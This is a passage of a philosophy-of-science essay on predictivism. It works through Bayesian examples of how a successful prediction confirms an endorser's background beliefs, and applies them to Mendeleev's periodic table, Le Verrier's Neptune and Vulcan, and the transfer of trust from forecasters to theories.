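The objection of principle remains, since the endorser's reasons are still facts about a person. A pluralist can accept this because Eva, the evaluator in Barnes's examples, is asking what she should believe given what she can see, and she can see other people's reasons only indirectly. Barnes answered Leplin and two other critics of his book, Clark Glymour and David Harker, in a 2014 article, *The roots of predictivism*. According to PhilPeople, he defended his definition of novelty there, among other points.

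### Two sources of credit

Barnes opens his book with someone who has inherited a small fortune and must choose between two financial advisers. Both can explain in detail why investments rose and fell over the past five years, but one gave his explanation before the five years began and the other gave hers afterwards. Most people would hire the first. In the chapter *Predictivism and the Periodic Table of the Elements*, Barnes gives two reasons for this choice. Nobody can suspect a predictor of tailoring his account to the facts, and his success also confirms the background beliefs that led him to his prediction.

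For the second reason, Barnes distinguishes endorsing a theory from the success of its prediction, although the word "prediction" covers both. If the endorser is credible, the endorsement shows that he has some reason $R$ for the theory, made up of background beliefs that the evaluator may know nothing about. The success of the prediction then confirms $R$. Both the endorsement and the success raise the evaluator's belief in the theory.

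An invented example with Barnes's characters shows how the two fit together. Peter and Alex are competent scientists with the same public evidence about a theory $T$, which implies a fact $N$ that nobody has yet looked for. Eva gives $T$ a probability of 0.1 on the public evidence alone. There may be a sound reason $R$ for $T$ that she doesn't know, such as a well-founded view about which kinds of mechanism are plausible. If she knew there was such a reason, she would give $T$ a probability of 0.6.

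Peter endorses $T$ before anyone tests for $N$. Eva respects him and takes his endorsement to make $R$ 0.5 likely. Her probability for the theory is now

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35$$

No new observation has come in, and her belief has more than tripled because of what she takes Peter's confidence to mean.

Then someone observes $N$, which was certain if $T$ is true and had a 0.2 chance if $T$ is false. If $R$ holds, the chance of $N$ was $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If it doesn't, the chance was $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. So $N$ is evidence for $R$ as well as for $T$:

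$$P(R \mid N) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.68}{0.5 \times 0.68 + 0.5 \times 0.28} \approx 0.71 \qquad P(T \mid N) = \frac{0.35}{0.48} \approx 0.73$$

In the other scenario, Eva hears only from Alex, who adopts $T$ after the observation. The observation explains his change of mind, so he gives her no sign that he has a reason like $R$. Her probability for the theory rises from 0.1 to $0.1 / 0.28$, or about 0.36. She is twice as confident in the theory in Peter's scenario, even though the theory and the observation are the same in both.

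We can also work out how much of the difference comes from each of Barnes's two sources. If Eva had kept her belief in $R$ at 0.5 when $N$ came in, she would have ended at 0.62. So Peter's endorsement accounts for the rise from 0.36 to 0.62, and the confirmation of $R$ for the rise from 0.62 to 0.73. With these figures, Peter's advantage comes more from the trust Eva already had in him than from his being proved right.

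The example also makes precise Barnes's idea that prediction comes in degrees. The more strongly an endorsement suggests that the scientist has a good reason for it, the more support the theory gains.

| How likely $R$ is after the endorsement | Theory before the test | $R$ after the success | Theory after the success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Alex) | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 45% | 59% |
| 50% (Peter) | 35% | 71% | 73% |
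| 80% | 50% | 91% | 83% |

If the test had shown that $N$ was false, it would have refuted the theory, which implies $N$. Eva's belief in $R$ would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.31, and she would have had less reason to listen to Peter about the next theory he endorsed on similar grounds. The result would not have counted against Alex, because he had not committed himself to any view.

### How much does confidence show?

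The example depends entirely on the 0.5, which Glymour attacked in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Barnes argues that competent scientists don't endorse theories on insufficient evidence, so Eva may conclude that Peter has a reason even when she doesn't know what it is. Glymour found this "rather worse than unconvincing". If a competent scientist is only someone who revises his probabilities correctly, Peter may have no extra reason and may simply have thought the theory more probable than Alex did from the start. Glymour added that history doesn't support Barnes's claim either, since many scientists have endorsed theories on what later looked like insufficient evidence.

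Whether Peter's endorsement is evidence of a good reason depends on how often he endorses theories without one. Suppose that a hidden reason like $R$ exists for one in ten theories that look as promising as $T$. If Peter endorses 90% of the theories that have such a reason and 10% of those that don't, his endorsement makes $R$ 50% likely. If Alex has the same habits, his silence before the test makes $R$ about 1% likely, which is rounded to zero in the example. But if Peter endorses half of the theories without such a reason, his endorsement makes $R$ only 17% likely, and Eva's probability after the successful test is 53%. If he endorses theories just as readily with or without such a reason, his endorsement is no evidence for $R$, and Eva's probability after the test is 47% whether she listened to him or to Alex.

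So Glymour is right that competence alone doesn't guarantee a reason. This is a serious correction to Barnes's general claim, but Barnes's model can accommodate it, because the model already requires Eva to find Peter credible. She needs grounds for that, and the obvious ones are the other theories he has endorsed, including those that failed. Glymour found the argument from predictive success, whose premises are more explicit, "much more convincing", though he expected others to dispute it.

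An endorser's stated confidence may also be insincere or badly thought out. Barnes calls endorsers *virtuous* if the probabilities they post fit their own evidence and background beliefs, and *unvirtuous* otherwise. Suppose Alex's department expects everyone to support $T$. Once $N$ is known, he can announce that he gives $T$ a probability of 0.9, although his own beliefs justify only 0.36. Eva would be foolish to take his figure at face value. A preference for predictors protects her from people like this, much as Lipton's preference protects scientists from fudged theories, because before the test Alex could not have used $N$ to make his confidence look justified.

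The protection is incomplete, because a scientist can feel pressure to endorse a fashionable theory before a test as well as after one, and someone who wants attention may prefer to speak early. If their prediction comes true, their overstated confidence will look like insight.

### Peter and Alex on equal terms

The suspicion that some endorsers are unvirtuous is a fairly familiar defence of predictivism. Barnes's more distinctive claim is that the predictor has an advantage even when everybody is virtuous. He supports it with two Bayesian thought experiments that make Peter and Alex as alike as possible in different ways.

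One experiment makes Peter and Alex agree on how strongly $N$ supports $T$. In the figures used here, each thinks $N$ is five times as probable if $T$ is true as if it is false. When $N$ comes in, Peter, who believes $R$, moves from 0.6 to 0.88, and Alex moves from 0.1 to 0.36. Barnes shows that Eva ends up with a higher probability for $T$ when she hears from Peter than when she hears from Alex, as one would expect, since Peter is more confident.

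The other experiment gives Peter and Alex the same final probability for $T$, 0.88. Alex began lower, so he must treat $N$ as much stronger evidence for $T$ than Peter does. He must think $N$ is 67.5 times as probable if $T$ is true as if it is false, which means giving $N$ only about a 1.5% chance if $T$ is false. Alex therefore has a background belief of his own, which we can call $S$, that almost nothing except $T$ could produce $N$. Eva can't check either man's reason for his confidence, but Barnes shows that she should still assign $T$ a higher probability after hearing from Peter than after hearing from Alex.

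The invented figures help explain why. Suppose that Eva begins by trusting $S$ as much as she trusted $R$, at 0.5. If $S$ is true, $N$ had only about an 11% chance of occurring, because $T$ was improbable and nothing else was likely to produce $N$. If $S$ is false, the chance was 28%. Observing $N$ therefore lowers her belief in $S$ from 0.5 to 0.29, whereas it raised her belief in $R$ from 0.5 to 0.71. Her belief in the theory ends at 0.51 in Alex's case and 0.73 in Peter's. Peter's background beliefs led him to expect $N$, but Alex needs the same beliefs that led him to think $N$ probably wouldn't happen to explain why he finds it so impressive.

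This is the best part of Barnes's case. It answers the suspicion that Eva is merely impressed by confidence, and unlike the first step, the one from endorsement to reason, it doesn't depend on competent people always having good grounds. It does depend on Eva initially trusting the two men's hidden beliefs equally. If she knew that Alex was a much better scientist, his late endorsement could count for more than Peter's early one.

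From considerations like these, Harker concluded in 2008 that "it is time to leave predictivism behind", though he conceded that some weak versions of it may be true. He worried that people who hear about predictivism will think predictive success somehow more important than other signs that a theory is good, such as endorsement by reliable scientists. Barnes's model supports this worry to some extent, since most of Peter's advantage came from Eva's prior respect for him. Prediction is also unusually impressive in Barnes's example of the advisers. *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* (Schindler 2014) reports that Harker had complained earlier that the coin and similar examples persuade us only because we think their outcomes can't be predicted in principle. Many people think much the same of five years of market prices. Scientific predictions may be surprising, but they seldom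 concern outcomes that seem unpredictable in principle.

Some have doubted whether Barnes's view is a form of predictivism. According to Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz's *Introduction* (2014) to a journal issue on novel predictions, he defended it against this charge in a reply that year. The charge is fair if only the strong view counts as predictivism, since Barnes rejects that view, and one of his book's chapter titles announces "the demise of strong predictivism". His own view is a weak predictivism, of which he distinguishes two versions. In the *tempered* version, scientists pay attention to who predicted what because they take it as a sign of some other merit. In the *thin* version, predicted theories tend to have that merit, whether or not scientists take this into account. Barnes's evidence for the tempered version comes from chemistry.

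### Mendeleev's confidence

Barnes uses the periodic table as his main historical case. He argues that the discovery of gallium, scandium and germanium could confirm Mendeleev's background beliefs about chemistry and method for other chemists, but that the 62 elements already in the table could not. Unlike Howson and Franklin, he thinks it matters that Mendeleev was sure enough of the periodic law to risk his reputation on it before anyone had found the new elements.

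Mendeleev was much surer of the periodic law than his rival, the German chemist Lothar Meyer, who had essentially the same table. Scerri and Worrall (2001) recount in *Prediction and the Periodic Table* that Meyer thought it would be "rash to change the accepted atomic weights" on so uncertain a basis, and that he predicted no new elements. Mendeleev predicted new elements, called the periodic law a strictly established law of nature, and corrected other chemists' measurements to fit it. Uranium's accepted atomic weight of 120 left no suitable place for it in the table, so he doubled the figure to 240. He also lowered beryllium's weight from about 13.5 to fit between lithium (7) and boron (11). When Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium and measured its density as 4.7 grams per cubic centimetre, Mendeleev insisted that it should be about 6. Lecoq de Boisbaudran found that sodium had contaminated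 his sample, measured again, and got 5.935.

The historian Stephen Brush calls corrections like these *contrapredictions*. They fit Barnes's account well, since anyone who overrules the accepted data must have strong background beliefs, and other chemists could see Mendeleev relying on his. Schindler treats contrapredictions as a kind of prediction, and thinks the case does support predictivism when they are included. Mendeleev considered the correction to beryllium as important in the history of the periodic law as the discovery of scandium.

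Historians disagree about what convinced the chemists. Brush found that references to Mendeleev's table in the chemical literature became much more frequent once chemists began to discover the elements he had predicted. Their number roughly tripled between the first four years after publication and the decade from 1876. Brush called this the first case he had found in which scientists gave substantial weight to evidence because somebody had predicted it. He had looked for the same effect in the reception of general relativity, Alfvén's work on space plasmas and the big bang, and had not found it.

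Maher had offered the Royal Society's medal of 1882 as a sign of Mendeleev's new standing. Scerri and Worrall replied that the Society gave the medal jointly to Mendeleev and Meyer, and that the citation praises the "marvellous regularity" among the known elements without mentioning any newly discovered element. They also examined Brush's references. Of the 74 that he counted from the three years when chemists discovered the new elements, only 35 mention the discovery. They argued that it would be strange for an author who had accepted the periodic table because of gallium not to mention gallium.

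Barnes dismissed this reasoning as a "classic fallacy of social science", that of assuming people do only what they say they are doing. A citation might indeed leave out the evidence that mattered most, but Glymour found the reply glib and suggested a test. Barnes could have read the Society's citations for other medals awarded for a striking prediction, to see whether they usually mention the prediction. Without such a comparison, the omission counts somewhat against Barnes. The joint award is less of a problem for him. If Mendeleev's success supported the periodic law, it also supported Meyer's table, so a society that wanted to honour the law would have had reason to honour both men.

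Counting references doesn't settle much either way. A textbook author might mention gallium simply because it is in the table, and might leave it out because textbooks seldom explain why anyone came to believe their contents. The English chemist William Crookes provides better evidence. In 1877, after the discovery of gallium, he wrote that chemists must look forward "with anxious interest" to finding the element now called germanium. He wanted it found because it would throw light on the theory. At least one prominent chemist treated the predictions as a serious test, but he was writing about the theory, as Howson and Franklin would expect, and not about Mendeleev's judgement.

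The argument over beryllium is also awkward for Barnes. It lasted for years and ended in Mendeleev's favour only in 1889, after chemists had found all three new elements. If his successful predictions had greatly raised their trust in his background beliefs, one might have expected them to accept his correction sooner.

Mendeleev's record was also worse than a popular version of the story suggests. He had already predicted unknown elements in 1869, and over the years he predicted many that don't exist. Scerri and Worrall list nine predictions whose outcome became clear only later, of which five succeeded and four failed. In 1904 he was certain that there were elements lighter than hydrogen. He thought one of them, which he named newtonium, made up the ether, and he calculated its atomic weight as 0.17. He also expected gallium to melt between the melting points of aluminium and indium, but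 it melts at 30°C. Scerri and Worrall suspect that most of his predictions may have been wrong, depending on how one counts them.

Most of these failures can't have influenced the Royal Society in 1882, because nobody knew about them yet, but they help us judge what the successes of the 1870s showed. Mendeleev's predictions relied partly on the belief that atomic weight fixes the order of the elements without exception. This belief led him to insist that tellurium must weigh less than iodine, which is false, and chemists later arranged the table by atomic number instead. The belief was close enough to the truth to produce three famous successes, and an evaluator who took them as confirming it would have become more confident in something not quite right. Success can therefore raise the probability of $R$ without showing how far $R$ can be trusted.

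Barnes's argument requires that Mendeleev's successful predictions came from the periodic law. If Mendeleev had relied on something else, such as his general experience as a chemist, their success would have supported that experience more than the law. In 2014 the philosopher Andrea Woody questioned whether he had used his system to make them. A later comment, *How Mendeleev issued his predictions*, finds compelling evidence that he did, and that he worked from the known properties of an unknown element's neighbours in the table.

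Scerri and Worrall never denied that the predictions mattered. In his *Response to Barnes's critique of Scerri and Worrall*, Scerri complained that Barnes had taken them for predictivists. They claimed that fitting known facts into the table without special pleading, above all finding a place for argon, counted about as much as predicting new ones. On present evidence that is a reasonable summary. Glymour regretted that Barnes had rested a psychological claim on a single disputed episode, and asked why philosophers with theories about practical reasoning don't run experiments. His complaint applies to the claim about how scientists behave, but not to the argument about how Eva *should* reason, which doesn't depend on what chemists did in the 1880s.

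### From single theories to the beliefs behind them

If success mainly confirms the endorser's background beliefs, then a long run of successes across many theories should confirm whatever beliefs underlie them all. Barnes uses this idea to repair the old "no-miracles" argument for scientific realism, the view that our best scientific theories are at least approximately true. According to that argument, science is so successful that it would be a miracle if its theories were false.

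*Miracles, Trust, and Ennui in Barnes' Predictivism* (Magnus, 2011) distinguishes two forms of the argument from successful predictions to true theories. In the first, only a theory's truth could explain its success. Barnes rejects this and prefers what he calls the *miraculous endorsement* argument. Scientists keep endorsing theories that go on to make correct predictions, which would be a miracle if they were only guessing or fitting known facts. The best explanation is that their ways of choosing theories are reliable, a view close to White's. These methods depend on background theories, such as a theory of how a measuring instrument works, and would hardly be reliable if those theories were badly wrong. So the background theories are probably close to the truth.

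Suppose a geneticist endorses ten theories about ten different diseases, and nine of them make surprising predictions that come true. The truth of each theory would explain why its predictions succeeded, but not how one person came to choose nine good theories out of the many available. If she held some true beliefs about heredity in general, that would explain her choices, and the nine successes support those beliefs far more strongly than any one success could. For Barnes, novel success is evidence that the endorser is credible and "is not direct evidence of theory truth".

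Barnes saw a problem with how this process could begin. Good background theories explain why methods are reliable, and earlier reliable methods explain how scientists found those theories, but the first methods must have been at least slightly reliable for some other reason. If nothing explains their reliability, the realist has only moved the miracle back in time. Barnes tried to explain it with the example of the biologist William Bateson, an early champion of Mendel's genetics. Bateson trusted breeding experiments and careful counting, and according to Barnes neither commitment depended on any scientific theory of Bateson's day.

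Magnus was unconvinced. Breeding experiments are a guide to heredity only because animals reproduce in cages as they do in the wild, and we can imagine a world where they don't. So the reliability of Bateson's method was a fortunate fact about the world, and one could always ask for an explanation of that too. Magnus thinks the realist should admit that science began with a little luck. This seems the better answer, because a method is no less reliable if its first users were lucky to find it, and Eva can learn that Peter's judgement is good without knowing where he got it.

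Magnus's more important objection is that Barnes leaves out the limits of expertise. The miraculous endorsement argument lends "the glow of truth" to the successful predictor, as if she were an authority on everything, but nobody trusts a distinguished physicist equally on physics, vitamins and the last election. Magnus compares an expert to a microscope. We have a positive reason to believe what a microscope shows us that we can't check with the naked eye, because the same instrument also shows us things we can check. A physicist's success in physics gives us no such reason to believe her about vitamins, because she isn't using the same knowledge.

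The limits of a scientist's authority can be hard to mark. Someone who has studied viruses for thirty years deserves great trust about viral infections and rather less about bacterial ones, though the two may feel the same to a patient. To see where her authority weakens, an evaluator has to know that different kinds of pathogen cause the two illnesses. Magnus cites psychological research by Frank Keil and others in which even preschool children group experts by the underlying causes the experts understand. The evaluator therefore needs some true beliefs about the subject to judge how much a scientist's success in one part of it should count in another.

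## When credit passes from the person to the theory

Suppose an economist, Nora, warns that a small country's banks will fail within two years, and they do. She also has a theory that the currency union the country belongs to will break up. Eva has to decide how much the bank failures should change her opinion of that theory. They could change it in three ways.

The theory may have given the bank failures a higher probability than its rivals did. If it implies that banks in the weakest member countries will fail first, and economists who expect the union to survive thought those banks were safe, then by Bayes's theorem the failures raise the odds that the theory is true. This is *direct support*, and it would be just as strong if Nora had never mentioned the banks.

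The failures may also confirm another of Nora's beliefs, such as that banks are fragile when they depend on short-term loans from abroad. If her break-up theory relies on the same belief, Eva can reason from the failures to the belief and from the belief to the theory. This is support through a *shared premise*. To reason this way, Eva has to understand Nora's argument but doesn't have to think well of Nora.

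Or Eva may not understand any of the economics. She can still reason that Nora was right about something difficult, so Nora is probably a good judge of such matters, and Nora's endorsement is some evidence for the break-up theory. Only this case is *credit transfer*, because it is the only one in which Eva's opinion of Nora affects her confidence in the theory.

One success can support a theory in all three ways, so it is easy to count it twice. If Eva has already raised her probability for the break-up because the failures confirmed the belief about foreign loans, she shouldn't raise it again on the grounds that Nora was wise to hold that belief. Barnes's hidden reasons are a borderline case between a shared premise and credit transfer. If Eva knows what Peter's reason is, she can use it as a premise of her own, but if she knows only that he probably has one, she is relying on Peter.

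Readers of *AI 2027* may be relying on both a shared premise and a transfer of credit. They have found a shared premise if they look up the growth trend that Kokotajlo extended in 2021 and see that the new scenario also depends on it. If they are impressed by his sense of the obvious next step, they are transferring credit from him to the scenario.

### How much trust reaches the theory

Let $t$ be Eva's probability that Nora judges such matters well. Let $a$ be the probability of the break-up theory if she does, and $b$ its probability if she doesn't. Then

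$$P(T) = t\,a + (1 - t)\,b$$

Maher's formula for the coin is the special case in which good judgement guarantees a true theory, so that $a$ is 1.

Suppose $t$ starts at 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7, and Nora's whole forecasting record is four times as probable if she judges well as if she doesn't. The odds rise to 12 to 7, which makes $t$ about 0.63. If the theory has a 0.6 chance of being true when Nora judges well and a 0.2 chance otherwise, Eva's probability for it moves from

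$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.32 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.63 \times 0.6 + 0.37 \times 0.2 \approx 0.45$$

Nora's record raised the odds that she judges well by a factor of 4, but it raised the odds that her theory is true by a factor of only about 1.8. The second factor is smaller because good judges can hold false theories and bad judges can hold true ones.

Even less credit passes to the theory when good judgement makes little difference to whether the theory is right. Suppose the theory has a 0.35 chance of being right if Nora judges well and a 0.3 chance if she doesn't, perhaps because it concerns events so remote that nobody foresees them much better than anyone else. The same record still raises Eva's trust in Nora from 0.3 to 0.63, but it raises the theory's probability only from 0.315 to 0.33. In general, the theory's probability rises by the increase in trust multiplied by the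 gap between $a$ and $b$, so no record can raise it if $a$ and $b$ are equal.

| Likelihood ratio of the record | Trust in Nora | Theory, strong link (0.6 and 0.2) | Theory, weak link (0.35 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no record) | 30% | 32% | 31.5% |
| 4 | 63% | 45% | 33.2% |
| 16 | 87% | 55% | 34.4% |
| 64 | 96% | 59% | 34.8% |
| 1,024 | 99.8% | 59.9% | 35.0% |

The probabilities for the theory approach 60% and 35% but never pass them. A longer record can at most make Eva certain that Nora judges well, and once Eva is certain, the theory's probability is $a$. She would then learn nothing new about the union from another correct forecast about another country's banks, because Nora's record bears on the union only through her judgement. To raise the probability further, Eva would need evidence about the union itself, either direct or through a shared premise.

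Eva can't work out from Nora's record alone how much confidence in the theory it could justify at most. She would also have to know how often good judges are right about theories this ambitious, and there may be very few such theories to count. Nora's own confidence is some guide. If good judges know how far to trust their own opinions, and Nora gives the break-up a 40% chance, then Eva should not go above 40% on Nora's word alone.

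A forecaster's good record can even count against a theory they favour. If Eva had put the theory's probability at 60% on her own evidence and then learned that Nora, who has an excellent record, had put it at 40%, Eva would have a reason to lower her estimate. On Barnes's definition, Nora would not count as endorsing the theory for Eva.

### What the forecast and the theory must share

The calculation assumed that the judgement that let Nora forecast bank failures also produced her theory about the union. But she may have forecast the failures by reading the banks' accounts and taken the theory from a teacher she admired. If Eva thinks there is an even chance that the same judgement produced both, and that otherwise the record is irrelevant to the theory, her trust in the judgement behind the theory rises only to about 0.47, and her confidence in the theory rises to 0.39 instead of 0.45.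 When a theory has several authors, as *AI 2027* does, one author's record bears only on the parts that his judgement shaped.

It is hard to say what makes two judgements "the same". Barnes (2008), in *Back to epistemic pluralism*, explains a person's authority by her background beliefs. He counts as a belief any claim about theory, method or metaphysics to which she gives a probability very close to one, whether or not she has stated it. On this account, Eva can ask whether the forecast and the theory relied on the same beliefs. That question is more definite than whether two judgements are the same, but she can answer it only if Nora has explained both the forecast and the theory.

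Successful forecasters may also be wrong about why they succeed. Barnes opens his book by imagining a self-described psychic who makes many precise predictions about a stranger's life, all of which come true. The stranger concludes that this gives some support to the hypothesis that the psychic is clairvoyant. But if she says that her visions come from the planet Saturn, her success supports that claim much less, because she could be clairvoyant without understanding how. The stranger has good reason to take her next prediction seriously while still doubting her explanation.

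The forecast and the theory should also belong to the same field and cover a similar span of time. Barnes cites an early statement of the point about fields in Plato's *Laches*, where Socrates says we should care about people's opinions if they are authorities on the matter in hand. Someone who wants to excel at athletics should listen to a competent trainer. In the formula, a mismatch of fields brings $a$ and $b$ closer together, as in the weak link. Magnus distinguishes "wholesale" arguments, which try to justify belief in most of science at once, from "retail" arguments about particular things, and thinks that trust in experts can support only the retail kind. Nora's admirers likewise have to argue separately for each new subject on which they want to believe her. A difference in time span can weaken the link in the same way, but we need evidence to know how quickly accuracy falls with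 distance in time.

Suppose that another economist, Omar, forecast the same bank failures but expects the union to survive. Eva's trust in both economists rises equally. She can't give both theories a probability of 0.6, because they contradict each other. If she became certain that both economists were good judges and had nothing else to go on, she could give neither theory more than 0.5. Nora's record favoured her theory when Eva knew only about Nora, but the two records together favour neither side. They also suggest that the forecasts came from something the two economists share, such as attention to foreign loans, and not from the beliefs they disagree about.

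The philosopher Cornelis Menke makes a related argument about whole theories. As Votsis and colleagues summarise it, if a single theory made most of the successful predictions in a mature field, its success is unlikely to be due to chance. Menke's examples were nineteenth-century optics and theories of gravity. He also had to answer the objection that we may have overlooked successful predictions by theories that eventually lost. Eva has the same problem, because she may have heard of Nora only after the banks failed. Before she transfers any credit, she should look for people like Omar, who made the same forecast but drew a different lesson from it.

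Finally, credit passes from the person to the theory only if the evaluator doesn't already have the person's reasons. Suppose that Eva, in the previous example with the scientists Peter and Alex, now knows the sound reason $R$ herself. She gives their theory $T$ a probability of 0.6 whether or not Peter endorses it, because his endorsement mattered only as a sign of $R$. The observation $N$ then raises her probability to 0.88, the same as Peter's, even if she hears only from Alex, who adopted $T$ after the observation. When she didn't know $R$, she ended at 0.73 in Peter's case and 0.36 in Alex's, so knowing $R$ removes the whole difference. If White is right that we can't be sure how good our own reasons are, Peter's success might still reassure her that reasons like $R$ are sound, but that benefit would be smaller and would concern her own standards as much as Peter.

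David Harker takes a similar view of prediction in general. According to Douglas and Magnus, he regards it as a fallible sign that a theory explains things well, and one that we don't need when we can judge the explanation directly. They reply that working scientists never have perfect knowledge, so the ideal evaluator is a poor guide to the value of prediction. The two positions are compatible, since scientists usually can't judge everything directly.

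A forecaster who fully explains her reasoning makes her track record less important. If Nora publishes her argument and Eva understands it, Eva can judge the premises and no longer needs to judge Nora. If the argument turns out to be bad, Eva may believe the theory less than she did before.

### If Eva already trusts them both

If knowing Peter's reason makes his prediction irrelevant, trusting him may do so too. Syrjänen argues along these lines against Barnes. Suppose that Eva trusts Alex, and that after $N$ comes in he gives the theory a higher probability than she does. She should infer, as she did with Peter, that Alex has some further reason for it, since otherwise he would not be so confident. Syrjänen concludes that if trust in an endorser is what raises the theory's probability, it should not matter whether the endorser predicted or accommodated $N$. Harker had already objected that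 Barnes shows only that, other things being equal, scientists should prefer theories that reputable people endorse.

Barnes's definitions seem to rule this out, because someone who needs $N$ to endorse $T$ has no other reason that would be enough by itself. But Syrjänen fairly replies that Alex may need $N$ and still know more than Eva, or see more clearly what $N$ implies. If Eva trusts both men completely and each ends at 0.88, she should end at 0.88 in either case.

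Syrjänen also doubts that an endorsement needs much explaining, since people may express confidence in a theory because they are naturally overconfident or want to impress their colleagues. Jarrett Leplin argued in 2009 that someone who endorses a theory before the test results are in may discredit himself.

The best answer to Syrjänen separates the endorsement of a theory from what happens afterwards. He is right that, before anyone observes $N$, Eva should give the same weight to equally confident people whom she trusts equally. Overconfidence could explain why somebody endorsed a theory, but not why its predictions came true, let alone a long run of successes. Once $N$ is observed, it bears differently on the two men's hidden beliefs. In the earlier example where both end up equally confident, it raised Eva's trust in Peter's beliefs and lowered her trust in Alex's.

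Syrjänen accepts that a successful prediction can remove remaining doubts about the predictor, but he thinks these doubts are only the familiar worry that accommodators select or adjust their theories badly. The example doesn't support him, because Alex is honest and has adjusted nothing, yet Eva has less reason to believe him than to believe Peter.

This answer works only while Eva's trust is incomplete, so Syrjänen's argument is sound for an evaluator who already knows whom to trust. But Eva has to learn whom to trust somehow. Alex can't earn her trust by agreeing with a result everyone has seen, any more than Sam could by reading out 99 tosses he had watched. Alex could earn it through earlier predictions or by giving arguments she can check. If Eva later has to judge another theory that Peter and Alex both endorse on similar grounds, Peter's success gives her a reason to listen to him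 that she doesn't have for Alex.

### Le Verrier's two planets

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier made the same kind of inference twice. The first led to the discovery of a planet, and the second led astronomers to search for one that doesn't exist.

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. One possible explanation was that Newton's law of gravity was slightly inaccurate so far from the sun. Le Verrier assumed that the law was exact and that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and he worked backwards from the discrepancies to the planet's position. He announced a position on 31 August 1846, then wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory to ask him to look. On 23 September, the night the letter arrived, Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had given. A point chosen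 at random along the band of sky where the planets move would be that close about once in 180 attempts.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the sun shifts slowly, and the pull of the known planets explains most of the shift. He found that 38 seconds of arc per century remained unexplained (a second is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the modern figure is 43). He considered whether Venus might be heavier than astronomers believed, but a heavier Venus would also have disturbed the earth's orbit, so he proposed that a planet or a group of small bodies lay between Mercury and the sun.

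Late that year a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a small black disc crossing the sun in March. Le Verrier visited and questioned him, and was convinced. The planet became known as Vulcan, and astronomers looked for it for decades, during eclipses and on days when it should have crossed the sun. Observers reported several more sightings, but none was confirmed. Le Verrier died in 1877, still believing in Vulcan. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains the extra drift without a new planet.

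Le Verrier's discovery of Neptune gave people in 1860 good reason to trust his claim that Mercury had an unexplained drift, because both results came from his great skill at working out how planets disturb each other. The evidence for Vulcan also included a black spot that Lescarbault, an amateur, reported seeing on the sun. Deciding whether to believe him required a different skill, and Neptune was no evidence that Le Verrier had it. Emmanuel Liais, a French astronomer working in Brazil, said that he had been watching the sun at the same time as Lescarbault and had seen no such spot.

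Nobody with a different explanation of Mercury's drift had a record comparable to Le Verrier's. In England, John Couch Adams had calculated a similar position for Neptune, but he too had assumed Newton's law and an unseen planet, so his result supported Le Verrier's method rather than a rival.

It also mattered who was judging. A newspaper reader could judge the prediction of Vulcan only by Le Verrier's success with Neptune. Other astronomers could follow the calculations, so for them Neptune mostly confirmed two beliefs they shared, that Newton's law was accurate even at great distances and that unexplained movements were a sign of unseen bodies. The second belief was reasonable. In 1844 Friedrich Bessel had inferred from a wobble in the motion of the star Sirius that it had an invisible companion, and in 1862 Alvan Graham Clark saw the companion through a new telescope.

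Likeness of field was the condition that actually failed, though it appeared to hold. Both problems were about planetary orbits, and Le Verrier used the same mathematics for both. But Mercury is so close to the sun that Newton's law is measurably inaccurate there, and nobody in 1859 had a good way of knowing this. An evaluator uses her own background beliefs to decide whether two problems are alike, so if she shares the predictor's mistake, she will think they are alike when they aren't.

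Suppose a reader first gave a 0.3 probability that Le Verrier had good judgement about unseen planets, and took the discovery of Neptune to be 100 times as probable if his judgement was good as if it was poor. The discovery would raise that probability to about 0.98. But if she thought that even a good judge's explanation of Mercury's orbit had only a 0.6 chance of being right, her confidence in Vulcan could not exceed 0.6, however much she trusted Le Verrier. She would give Vulcan a probability of about 0.59, which leaves a substantial chance that there was no planet.

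Le Verrier's success also shows how easy it is to credit the wrong premise. He started from Bode's law, a numerical rule about the spacing of the planets, and arrived at an average distance for Neptune of about 36 times the earth's distance from the sun. The true figure is about 30. He still got the direction right because the error in distance had little effect on it in the years around 1846. Bode's law had already given the right distance for Uranus and the right location for the asteroid belt, as Douglas and Magnus relate, but it had no theory behind it, and it was discredited partly because Neptune turned out to be far from the distance it predicted.

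Philosophers who doubt that success is a sign of truth use this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Timothy Lyons's 2006 discussion of the assumptions behind the Neptune prediction as an example of false claims that helped produce impressive successes. Some realists reply that a success supports only the parts of a theory that produced it. Eva should follow the same rule with Nora's beliefs, but it is harder to apply before the answer is known. Astronomers needed only months to learn that Neptune's distance did not fit Bode's law, but 69 years to learn that Newton's law, which had worked so well for Neptune, was not exact for Mercury.

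### When a forecast fails

A failed forecast can count against a theory in the same three ways. If a theory implies that something will happen and it doesn't, the theory is false, whoever made the forecast. If the theory only made the event likely, the failure makes the theory less likely to be true.

The failure to find Vulcan was modest direct evidence against Newton's theory, because it removed one way of reconciling the theory with Mercury's orbit. It did not refute the theory, which did not imply that Vulcan existed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described scientific research programmes as having a hard core of claims, which supporters keep, and a protective belt of further hypotheses, which they adjust when something goes wrong. In these terms, positing Neptune and positing Vulcan were both adjustments to the belt that protected Newton's law. Both led to new predictions, as Lakatos thought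 good adjustments should, but only the prediction about Neptune was true.

A failure can also count against a background belief. Douglas and Magnus discuss two approaches to explaining why people who grow up in harsh conditions are often small. One treats small size as an adaptation, and the other treats it as damage. Someone using the adaptation approach might hypothesize that smaller people do better when food is scarce because they need less of it. If a test showed that they don't do better, the hypothesis would fail, and its failure would count somewhat against the adaptation approach. A theory about another trait that relied on the same approach would lose a little support too.

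A theory can lose only so much credit through a person, just as it can gain only so much. If Eva lost all trust in Nora's judgement, her probability for the break-up theory would fall to 0.2, the probability she gives it if Nora lacks good judgement. It could not fall further for that reason alone. It would fall below what Eva would have believed without hearing from Nora only if Nora endorsed false theories more readily than true ones. That is a much stronger claim than that Nora is unreliable, and one or two mistakes will rarely establish it.

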